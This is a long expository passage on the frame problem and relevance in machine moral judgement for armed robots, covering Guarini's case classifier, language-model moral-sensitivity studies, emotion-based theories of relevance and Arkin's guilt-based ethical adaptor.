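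Under a stricter default, the robot would hold fire whenever the scene contained something that its constraints did not cover, but it would then never fire, because every scene contains such things. A goat on the road, a bicycle against a wall or a light in a window could each matter in some circumstances, though they usually don't. To be of any use as a weapon, the robot would have to work out which of the uncovered things mattered in a given scene, and it could not do this from its constraints.

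## Learning what is relevant from examples

Programmers can train a neural network without writing rules for it. They give it descriptions of cases together with the right verdicts, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its verdicts match the ones supplied. Dancy suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini built one, the Moral Case Classifier, and used it to examine this suggestion.

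### Eighteen phrases about Jack and Jill

The classifier's cases are described using 18 phrases, each with its own numerical code. The phrases cover two people (Jack and Jill), two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people.

The network receives a case one phrase at a time. The code for "Jill" goes into eight input units, which send signals to 24 hidden units. Another 24 units, the context units, copy the hidden units' values and feed them back when the code for "kills" arrives, so the network combines each phrase with what came before. A single output unit classifies the act, with a target of 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

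Guarini trained the network in two ways. In "straight" training, the target stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In "subcase" training, the network had to classify the case as it came in, just as the lieutenant on the hillside had to reach a new verdict after each thing her interpreter told her. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked on some networks that straight training could not train. Guarini's later simulations used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

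### A space of similar cases

After the network processes a case, its hidden units hold 24 numbers, which define a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the 326 points varied most. He plotted the 14 directions with the most variation by drawing each case as a coloured cone, whose position, size, tilt and colours showed the case's values along those directions.

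The most important direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Cases generally lay further towards the impermissible end the more they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of innocents. Self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved cases towards the permissible end. The network arranged the cases this way as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being told which cases were alike.

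One group of cases came from a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself within nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The network learned both verdicts. But when he measured distances in the space, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

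He used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between a point and the group's average. Suppose group A has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, while group B has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 6 is 6 units from A's average and 4 from B's, but it is 1.5 standard deviations from A's average and 4 from B's, so it fits better with A.

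Guarini attributes the mismatch to the network weighing the features twice. Escape from a burden outweighs killing in the connections leading to the hidden units, but killing outweighs escape in the connections leading to the output. Each feature pushes in the same direction both times, but with different strength.

### Guarini's middle position

Two further tests supported this reading. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although Guarini had never directly trained it on a case without further details. He then replaced the action with a code that the network had never received, so that the case amounted to "Jill *blank* Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this case as permissible. He concluded that killing counted against an act, that escape from a burden counted in its favour, and that killing outweighed escape when both were present.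 The network therefore behaved as if it had contributory standards.

A holist might reply that the network treated killing-to-escape-a-burden as one indivisible feature. Guarini answers that this would not explain why adding either part moved a case in a regular direction. He also finds no explanation in the mix of cases, because 37 combined escape from a burden with killing and 37 combined it with allowing to die.

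This is good evidence against indivisible wholes, but Dancy does not believe in them. Guarini's argument against Dancy's own holism relies on an example about a cave, not on the network. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. In one version they have to kill him, in another wound him badly, and in a third only ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him, as we should expect if killing still counts against the act but saving everyone outweighs it. If saving everyone had stopped the killing from counting at all, killing him would be no more objectionable than asking him to move.

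Dancy could accept this about the cave and still find other cases where a reason does stop counting. The network's results don't show whether such cases exist either, because Guarini chose the cases and the verdicts. If he had trained it on cases in which some feature counted sometimes for an act and sometimes against it, a network with hidden units could probably have learned that too. Guarini warns that what holds for such a simple network may not hold for more complex ones.

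Guarini's own position lies between Dancy's and the view that every feature always counts in the same direction by the same amount. He thinks a feature keeps its direction as long as certain conditions hold, and that the list of those conditions is "surveyable", which another of his papers, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, explains as having restricted length and complexity. How much the feature counts may depend on more things than anyone could list. Planning, for example, makes a bank robber's killings worse, but in a war of self-defence it might make killing less bad by keeping it within the law. Guarini also considers the possibility that a network's space might show strong moral tendencies that nobody could state in a usable sentence. A designer could then have a machine that followed moral standards the designer couldn't write in a manual.

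### Facts with no input

The test with the blank is worrying because the network would still have returned "permissible" if Guarini had assigned the unused code to the word "tortures". It had learned nothing that connected the code with torture.

Most facts do not even have a code. Write e(s) for the input that a situation s produces and f for whatever the network does with its input. If two situations produce the same input, so that

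e(s₁) = e(s₂), then f(e(s₁)) = f(e(s₂)).

This holds for every possible f, so more hidden units or longer training would not help a network that has no input for the irrigation schedule. Learning from examples therefore does not address the isotropy problem if the examples are described in a fixed vocabulary.

Guarini acknowledges that he gave his network the features it needed. He compares "Jack rapes Jill" with "Huey enslaves Dewy", which share no stated feature. Somebody who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. He suggests that a separate system could extract features like this and pass them to the network, which would need some new training to use them. He calls the proposal "very sketchy" and notes that it assumes situations are described in language. People often see or hear what is happening, and turning that into something like language may lose part of it.

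The classifier also could not give an investigator the reasons for its verdict. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes the reasons as implicit in the space and says that the network cannot represent or provide them on its own.

### Systems that accept any description

A language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It accepts any text, including both "the field is due for water tonight" and "he has a rifle", so it doesn't have the fixed vocabulary that limited Guarini's network. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) cite a recent funding call from American military research offices as a sign of interest in AI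 tools for ethically complex military decisions.

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to connect one part of a text with another. In each layer of the network, every word receives a weight for each word before it, and the network mixes in information from those words accordingly. In the standard version, the weight that word i gives to word j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

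Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes for words i and j, and the sum runs over all the words available to word i. Training determines how the network computes these lists, so nobody has to write a rule connecting irrigation with digging. A sentence about canals on page 1 can affect how the model processes the word "spade" on page 40.

Dennett's R2D1 was still examining irrelevant implications when the bomb went off. An attention layer is also exhaustive, comparing every pair of words in its input, but it does this in parallel and in a fixed number of steps. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs, and one of 100,000 words has about five billion, which takes a lot of computation but is possible on modern hardware. This weakens the frame problem as it applied to the robots of the 1980s. Attention lets any fact in the text affect the answer, but experiments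 are needed to show whether the right facts do.

### Tidy stories and cluttered ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people recruited online. The models, released between May 2024 and February 2025, were GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both the models and the people read short moral stories, named up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and suggested what further information would help.

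Other recruits then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each model, β, with the human answers fixed at zero. On this scale, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A score of 0.33 means a 58 percent chance, for example, and a score of −0.35 means 41 percent.

The first experiment had 590 judges and used 12 published stories, including the well-known one about Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife. The second had 586 judges and used 12 stories adapted from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one story, Ethan visits a home to check whether it suits a rescue cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height, but also three thin children in threadbare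 clothes who try to hug him. He reports what he has seen, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else.

The scores for picking out morally relevant features were as follows:

| Model | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference from people |
| o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
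| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Four models beat people on the published stories and none did worse, but on the cluttered stories three did worse than people and none did better. In the later steps, no model was significantly worse than people at explaining why its chosen features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. This fits Guarini and Bello's worry quite well, because the models' weakness was in finding the relevant facts.

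The result is less dramatic than the change of sign suggests. Even at the lowest score, judges would prefer the model's list about two times in five. The human answers were also unusually good, because the researchers picked the best one for each story but used each model's first attempt. Nine professional philosophers whose answers went through a similar selection did no better than the other people.

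It is also unclear what caused the decline, because the second set of stories was new to the models, contained more clutter and used less loaded language. GPT-4o, which did not fall below the human level, had edited the stories to add the clutter, so it may have had an advantage in ignoring such details.

The question about further information matters a lot for the lieutenant's case, because she will get the irrigation schedule only if someone thinks it might help. Four of the six models did better than people on this question with the published stories. With the cluttered stories, Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better, although it was worse than people at picking out the relevant features already in the story. A system may therefore be good at asking for relevant facts but poor at recognising the ones it already has, or the reverse.

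### Right answers for the right reasons

Judges who compare finished answers cannot easily tell whether a model used the relevant facts or just produced the kind of answer people like. In 2026, Julia Haas and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities addressed this problem in *Nature*. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

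The distinction matters most in cases that nobody has tested. A model that spares surrendering soldiers because it has learned to react to white cloth will make no mistakes when they show it, but will fail to recognize a surrender without it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, quotes the paper as saying that proof of competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

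Haas and colleagues identify several obstacles to getting such proof. One is what they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Another is that moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these include non-moral and morally irrelevant ones, and treats the failures researchers have found as evidence against robust moral competence in current models.

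### False alarms

A reasoner can go wrong by missing a relevant fact or by responding to an irrelevant one. Shaw and colleagues tested for the second mistake. They placed 30 short stories and 30 images, each pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, before unrelated moral questions. One story, for example, was about a foul smell. They tested three small models that anyone can download, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

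Many of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these questions, an unpleasant story lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of making the moral choice by more than 30 percent on average. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so part of the effect apparently came from adding any story at all. Across the models, the largest average drop relative to a neutral story was a little over 10 percent. GPT-4.1's answers changed less, and the stories made no significant difference to them on two further sets of questions that asked it to judge other people's conduct.

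Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and with some models it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3-4B connected the distracting story to the question by reasoning that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which might influence what the user would do.

That reasoning is not absurd, because the mood would be relevant if someone asked what the user was likely to do. But the model wrongly treated a question about what to do as a question about what people tend to do. Isotropy makes such mistakes hard to prevent. A designer cannot simply tell the model to disregard smells, because a chemical smell near a suspected bomb could be the most important fact available. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance depends on context and do not guarantee that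 their distractors would be irrelevant for every purpose.

### Stable lists from the models of 2026

Larger and newer models seem to be much less affected by distraction. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Some of these researchers also reported the decline in 2025, and the group describes the new findings as more optimistic.

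Their test, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases that cover 50 combinations of moral themes in four social settings. Each model had to list all the morally relevant features of a case, first without noise and then with it. The noise was one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, a set of irrelevant details, or an unrelated conversation earlier in the chat. A model that can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones should produce much the same list each time.

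To compare the lists without a human or machine judge, the researchers used a program that turns each piece of text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. If A is the clean list and B the noisy one, the score is

S(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b),

where the sum runs over every feature a in A, and the maximum is over every feature b in B. In other words, each feature on one list looks for its best match on the other, and the score is the average of those matches. The researchers also calculated it in the opposite direction.

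Nemotron 3 Super had the lowest average, at 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 had the highest, at 0.86. To set a floor, the researchers measured how similar each model's lists were for unrelated cases. The floors ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Every model stayed well above its own floor under every kind of noise. A much smaller model from 2024, Qwen2.5 0.5B, often fell to about the floor, so the measure can detect failure.

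The noise changed how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content differently, but they cannot rule out that some of the changes were moral.

An average can hide the loss of a single fact. Suppose a clean list has ten features, one of which is that the man had surrendered. The noisy list omits the surrender, and the nearest match for it is an unrelated item at 0.5. The other nine features each have a match of 0.9. The score is (9 × 0.9 + 0.5)/10 = 0.86, equal to the best average in the study, but the list would be useless without the surrender.

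MORPH-1K also rewards a model for giving the same answer to both versions of a case, even if it misses the decisive fact in both. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing generic, template-like lists would appear perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to establish that models do well on clean cases. The clean cases in MORPH-1K are very clean because GPT-5.4 wrote them to illustrate particular moral themes and the researchers kept the clearest examples.

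So the test gives fairly good evidence that leading models of early 2026 can ignore irrelevant material in a written case. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice an unexpected fact that did matter, as the lieutenant needed to do.

### Judging from pictures

A robot beside a road would start with camera images. Several groups have tested the moral judgement of vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

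*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, from March 2026, compares models' judgements of scenarios presented in words and visually. It reports that with visual input, models lost their sensitivity to the number of lives an act would save and were more likely to put self-interest before loyalty to friends. A weapon that lost its sensitivity to the number of lives when given visual input could not apply the rule of proportionality, even if it passed every written test on the subject.

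The paper also counts it as a failure that the models ranked different social groups less sharply when they saw pictures. This is harder to accept as a failure, because a robot might be better if it gave equal weight to the lives of people from different groups.

Irrelevant pictures seem to do less damage. When Shaw and colleagues placed an unpleasant image before a written question, the largest average drop from the models' normal behaviour was 1.14 percent, for Gemma-3-4B. The problem is more serious when the picture contains the facts the model has to use.

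*MM-SCALE* (2026) warns that a model can reach a plausible verdict while ignoring relevant parts of an image or relying on visual details that are not there. It therefore pairs each image with a written scenario and records whether people based their judgement on the text, the image or both. In a weapon, either error could be deadly, whether the system overlooks a white cloth or detects a detonator that does not exist.

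### Who chose the facts?

The writer of a test case has already picked out much of what is relevant before a model reads it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues describe how writers of moral stories leave out background clutter and eye-catching but irrelevant details such as the weather, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a question that marks the story as a dilemma. Readers also expect writers to mention things for a reason, so including a fact suggests that it matters.

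If a language model is given a paragraph about the man with the spade that includes the irrigation schedule, and it advises holding fire, it has done something useful that Guarini's classifier could not have done. But the writer of the paragraph had already picked out the schedule for the model, just as the interpreter picked it out for the lieutenant from everything he knew about the valley.

The cluttered stories from 2025 still provide some of this help, but less of it. Ethan's story is less than a page long and contains everything he needs to notice. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 864,000 frames during an eight-hour night watch, and the decisive fact may not be in any of them.

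Test pictures go through similar selection. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 600 images chosen for being "visually self-contained", meaning that people can judge them without a caption. A photograph of a man digging would not qualify. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses another collection, in which each example has a label showing whether the moral violation is mainly in the text or in the image, so someone had to find the violation before the model was given the example.

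Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning models need in the real world, because they mainly check whether models match human judgements. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) examined what can go wrong in translating a dilemma into text. He altered cases from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives, and found that classifiers trained on the collection were substantially less accurate on the altered cases.

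An engineer could try to bridge the gap by having one model describe the camera's view and another judge the description. The judging model could use anything in the description, but the describing model would have to select what to include. If it wrote "a man is digging beside a road at night" and left out the channel beside him, the judging model would receive the same input for the two situations it needed to tell apart, as Guarini's network would. A single model that takes in images directly avoids this problem, but it would still lack the schedule, which is in the canal-keeper's house.

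A better arrangement might let the judging model request another look at the metal plate, or information about whether anyone in the village waters his field at night. The results on further information suggest that even models from 2024 could sometimes generate useful questions about written stories. But those models were under no time pressure, and the judges assessed whether the questions seemed relevant, not whether the answers would have led to better decisions.

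### Detecting relevance or matching familiar cases

The results on published stories are weak evidence of whether models can find relevant facts in unfamiliar cases. Psychologists have discussed Heinz and his wife's medicine for decades, so a model could have learned which features people usually mention. The unpublished stories are better evidence because no model could have memorised them. Three of the six models from 2024 and 2025 still did about as well on them as selected human answers, so those three must have recognised at least some of the relevant features.

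A sceptic can object that the new stories were made of familiar elements. Terminal illness, shoplifting and neglected children appear in many texts, usually alongside moral commentary, so the models may only be matching new stories to old ones.

But matching can let a system handle cases quite unlike its examples. Guarini's network learned from 59 cases and then had to classify 267 new ones. A language model can also combine facts from different subjects. It may have read that farmers take turns using canal water, that opening a channel involves digging, and that insurgents bury bombs at night. It could then work out that an irrigation schedule bears on whether to shoot someone digging at night, without having seen the three facts together. People probably notice many relevant facts in the same way. A system that could do this reliably would meet much of what isotropy demands, even if the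 process were called matching.

Familiar ingredients can also mislead. A model that has learned to associate irrigation with innocent farmers might hold fire whenever anyone mentions water. To find out, researchers could present the case of the man with the spade in several versions. The figures below are the odds that he is laying a bomb, using the invented numbers from the original case:

| What the model learns | Odds of a bomb |
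|---|---|
| Nothing about irrigation | 9 to 1 |
| The field is due for water tonight | 1 to 1 |
| The field is not due for water tonight | 81 to 1 |
| The field is due, but insurgents use the schedule as cover | 9 to 1 |

A model that only associates irrigation with farmers would probably get the last two versions wrong. A harder version of the test would place the schedule among several hundred pages of village records, so that including it would not hint that it was relevant. Researchers would also need many such cases with different hidden links, because developers could train a model on this one once it was published. MORPH-1K, by contrast, changes only what should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same.

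Until someone runs tests like these, it seems most reasonable to conclude that language models can partly do open-ended relevance detection, for facts that somebody has put into words. They accept facts that no designer listed, and the newer ones are hard to distract. Nobody has shown how unusual a connection can be before they miss it. The evidence from pictures is weaker and less encouraging, and Kilov, Guyot and colleagues warn against inferring from success on written cases that a model would be morally competent in practice.

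## Emotion as a way of finding what matters

A language model can use the irrigation schedule once somebody has put it into words, as the lieutenant could once her interpreter mentioned it. But people also notice things unprompted, and sometimes feel uneasy about a scene before they can say what is wrong with it. Guarini and Bello suggested that emotion may be part of how people cope with isotropy. They also thought a robot without emotions would lack one way of understanding the people around it.

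Emotion could help in three different ways:

- by directing attention to the facts that matter;
- by ending a search for further facts or consequences that could otherwise go on forever;
- by letting someone understand other people through simulating their states in herself.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a kitchen timer can end a search without identifying any relevant facts.

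### De Sousa on attention

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions are how people escape the frame problem. In his view, emotions control salience, or how strongly things stand out in perception and thought. When someone hears a burglar, fear keeps her attention on the door, so she does not consider the wallpaper and then dismiss it.

Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, finds three reasons in de Sousa's discussion why reasoning alone could not identify which facts matter. People know too many facts to assess each one, they often have little time, and the facts have a potentially infinite number of consequences, which even a reasoner with unlimited patience could not work through. Emotion avoids these problems by favouring some facts before the person has assessed any.

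De Sousa compared this with perception. Fodor's perceptual modules are fast because they ignore most of what a person knows, and de Sousa thought that emotions "temporarily mimic" this encapsulation. In his account, children acquire emotional responses by learning "paradigm scenarios", which pair a type of situation with a normal response to it, and later refine them through stories and art. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a pilot who feels terror at once on seeing a red warning light, though nobody is born afraid of small red lights. Emotions can therefore attach to things that did not exist when they evolved, which gives some reason to hope that they can cope with unforeseen situations.

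But a system that ignores most facts is not isotropic. While the lieutenant fears a bomb, she focuses on the metal plate and doesn't think about farming. This speeds up her decision but makes her more likely to overlook irrigation. De Sousa's mechanism seems to make reasoning manageable by suspending isotropy, so it is important that the suspension is temporary. If her fear fades and she begins to pity the man, she will notice other facts, and over several minutes she may consider more than either emotion alone would have allowed.

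Majeed argues that emotions can direct attention without encapsulation. They make things seem good or bad, and people attend to whatever seems good or bad, whether or not the emotion took account of their beliefs. Encapsulation makes emotions faster, reduces mental effort and stops a person's knowledge from overriding the emotion. That last effect helps when a car is coming at you, but it would be dangerous in the lieutenant's case, because her fear would stay the same even after the interpreter explained about the canal.

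Emotion can also fail to pick out an obvious danger. Seager retells the story of a worker who was filling an empty petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. The story comes from the Darwin Awards, which are given to people who die through their own foolishness, and it may be exaggerated. The worker presumably knew that petrol vapour burns, but he felt no fear of the lighter when he needed that fear. Seager thinks de Sousa's theory can explain both such lapses and people's usual skill. He admits that the theory makes "a big assumption", namely that emotions direct attention to what is actually relevant, and that nobody can yet say how the brain does this.

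### The patient who could not choose a date

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. Many still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about their own lives. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls offering one such patient two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient said that was fine.

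Damasio explained such cases with his somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily feeling that experience has attached to an option or an outcome. When someone considers the option again, the feeling returns and counts for or against it, so she can drop a bad option without working through all its possible consequences. Damasio thought his patients could no longer reactivate these feelings when making decisions.

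The philosopher Dylan Evans developed this into what he called the search hypothesis of emotion. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, explains it with a branching tree, in which the first branches are possible actions and each later branch is a possible consequence of the one before. Suppose the lieutenant has three options, and each action or event has ten possible consequences. If she looks five consequences ahead, she faces 300,000 endings. Evans proposed that emotions give people a search strategy for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for deciding when an option is good enough to accept or bad enough to reject. Dread at the thought of killing a farmer might be enough for the lieutenant to rule out firing.

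Ransom objects that Evans does not explain how emotions could determine which branch a person explores next. One possible rule is to explore the most emotionally striking option first. This works if the person already has feelings about the option itself, perhaps because it once went badly. But if she has to imagine its consequences before she feels anything, she must start exploring the branch before she can apply the rule.

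The test for when to stop deliberating is easier to understand and build. A robot can stop when a score crosses a threshold or when two seconds have passed, and Damasio ended his patient's deliberations by naming a date. Stopping at the right moment is much harder, because it depends on whether the next fact would have changed the decision. At 90 percent the lieutenant thought she had enough evidence to fire, and if a feeling of certainty had ended her search then, she would have killed a man who was as likely to be a farmer as a bomber.

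### The gambling task

The best-known evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced in 1994. Players choose cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks pay $100 a card but include occasional large losses, so a player loses $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller losses, so a player gains $250 for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the $100 decks.

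In 1997 the group reported an experiment with ten healthy players and six patients that also measured how much the players sweated. The healthy players began to sweat more when they were about to choose from a bad deck, apparently before they could say that it was bad. The patients did not, and the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad kept choosing from them.

Later experiments made these results harder to interpret. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain why, so the feeling may not come before the knowledge. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still chose well but now sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which suggests that sweating may reflect the size of the stakes rather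 than a warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks in the original game pay well for the first few cards, so players must overcome an early preference for them. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing their minds rather than trouble with feelings as such.

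We would learn little about isotropy from the game even if Damasio's interpretation were right. The four decks are on the table, each card shows what the player has won or lost, and the player doesn't have to discover that some unrelated fact matters. At most, the game could show that emotions help people choose among options they have already been given.

The case of the patient with the two dates suggests the same thing. He was good at finding facts that might matter, such as the weather, which most people would not have considered, but he could not weigh them or stop looking for more. Ransom adds that such patients can find reasonable solutions to social and moral problems in the laboratory, as long as the problems are not their own. If they do this without somatic markers, people do not need the markers to pick out relevant facts, at least in problems described to them.

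A defender of emotion can reply that most of these patients grew up with healthy brains, and may have needed feelings to learn what matters even if they can now manage without them. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike the people injured later, these two also reasoned badly about social and moral problems in the laboratory. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that emotion may matter more for learning what is relevant than for using that knowledge later.

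### What has to come before the emotion

Ransom's main objection is that emotions depend on what they are supposed to provide. She uses Wheeler's distinction between two forms of the frame problem. In one, a person knows what kind of situation they are in and has to find the relevant information. In the other, they have to work out what kind of situation it is. For instance, an empty milk carton matters to somebody at the supermarket, but not once an earthquake has started.

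Ransom accepts that emotions, like habits and rules of thumb, help people find information once the situation is clear. She denies that emotions help them recognise the situation, because people's feelings about most things depend on it. A knife is useful for making supper but frightening in an attacker's hand. Darwin observed that soup in a beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor a beard is disgusting by itself. The appropriate feeling therefore seems to come after a person has recognised the situation, too late to help her do so. The lieutenant on the hillside needs to find out whether the man with the spade is a bomber or a farmer, but she might feel dread or pity depending on which she takes him to be.

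Some things seem frightening in any situation, as when a rabbit runs from a hawk whatever it was doing. Ransom replies that few things affect people so uniformly, and that the rabbit's flight is closer to a reflex than to the flexible intelligence the frame problem is about.

She also rejects the weaker claim that emotions help people recognise a situation, on the grounds that whatever triggers the right emotion must already have recognised the situation without its help. This seems hasty, because people often recognise a situation in stages. Imagine a soldier in a market street that suddenly goes quiet. His brain compares the noise with that of the previous ten minutes, which takes no understanding of the street, and the difference makes him uneasy. He does not yet know what is wrong, but his unease makes him stop and look around for longer than he otherwise would, and he notices that the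 shopkeepers have closed their shutters an hour early. This is close to Herbert Simon's 1967 suggestion that emotions work as interrupts, which suspend what a system is doing so that it can deal with something more urgent.

This kind of interrupt helps an agent facing open-ended evidence because it can prompt a search for facts that nobody has listed. But the soldier became uneasy only because his brain was already tracking the noise. In the lieutenant's valley, the canal was flowing as it did every night and nothing about the hillside was out of place, so her mistake would have been to feel too sure.

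### Predicting people without sharing their feelings

Guarini and Bello argued that a robot without emotions could not use its own emotions to predict what people will feel or do. This is almost true by definition. It matters more whether the robot could make these predictions in some other way, as people often do. A farmhand can tell from a ram's posture that it is about to charge without imagining what it is like to be a ram.

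Language models now provide a more direct test. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a given situation is probably feeling or how best to calm an angry colleague. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for the people in earlier studies. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising hints and false beliefs, but worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by accident. Whether such systems feel anything is disputed, but training on an enormous amount of human writing seems enough to explain the scores.

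These tests have the same weakness as the written moral cases. They use written descriptions, and a blurred figure in a night sight is much harder to interpret than a sentence about an angry colleague. Still, the results are good evidence against the general claim that predicting emotions requires having them.

Simulation, however, has the advantage that a soldier can imagine being the mother whose children are playing with toy guns near him, and understand her fear, without a theory of mothers, soldiers and toys. He considers her situation using his own ability to detect what matters. A robot with a closed feature list could not do this, because it would have no such ability. But a robot with open-ended relevance detection could presumably apply it to another person's situation whether or not it felt afraid, so simulation does not seem to require emotion.

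Simulation also needs the right starting facts. If the lieutenant asks what would bring her to a roadside at two in the morning with a spade and a sheet of metal, she may well answer "planting a bomb", because she has never had to water a field. To simulate the farmer, she would need to know that his crop is dry and that he gets the canal's water one night in ten. People simulate each other best when they live in similar ways, and soldiers in a foreign valley often live differently from the people they are watching.

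### A guilt value that withdraws weapons

The ethical adaptor is Arkin's attempt to put a moral emotion into an armed robot. The ethical governor checks an attack beforehand, and the adaptor responds afterwards if the attack did more harm than expected. Arkin and colleagues modelled only one moral emotion, guilt, because people who feel guilty about a particular act tend to behave differently next time. They state in a footnote that "guilt" refers to a number and does not imply that the robot feels guilty.

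After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. Let d be the actual damage of some type, d̂ (read "d-hat") the damage that the governor predicted, and t a tolerance. Guilt increases if

d − d̂ > t.

Criticism from operators can also increase it. The size of the increase after an attack is

guilt = a(β − θ),

where β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold set for the individual robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To calculate β, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds up the results, together with an adjustment from the operator. The weights in the demonstration were as follows:

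| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | infinite |
| Each noncombatant casualty | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 |

Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked, and did not recommend them for real missions.

In the demonstration, a simulated rotorcraft carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and its mission was of medium importance, so a was 0.75. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a nearby building. The adaptor counted the last two kinds of harm in the table as one unit each, left out the threshold and the operator's adjustment, and calculated

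0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. A guilt value of 57.75 disabled the bombs, so the robot used missiles against its next target. The missiles killed more civilians than predicted, which raised the guilt value to its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The robot could still do reconnaissance. The guilt value never falls during a mission, so the weapons stay disabled until people have reviewed what happened or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility.

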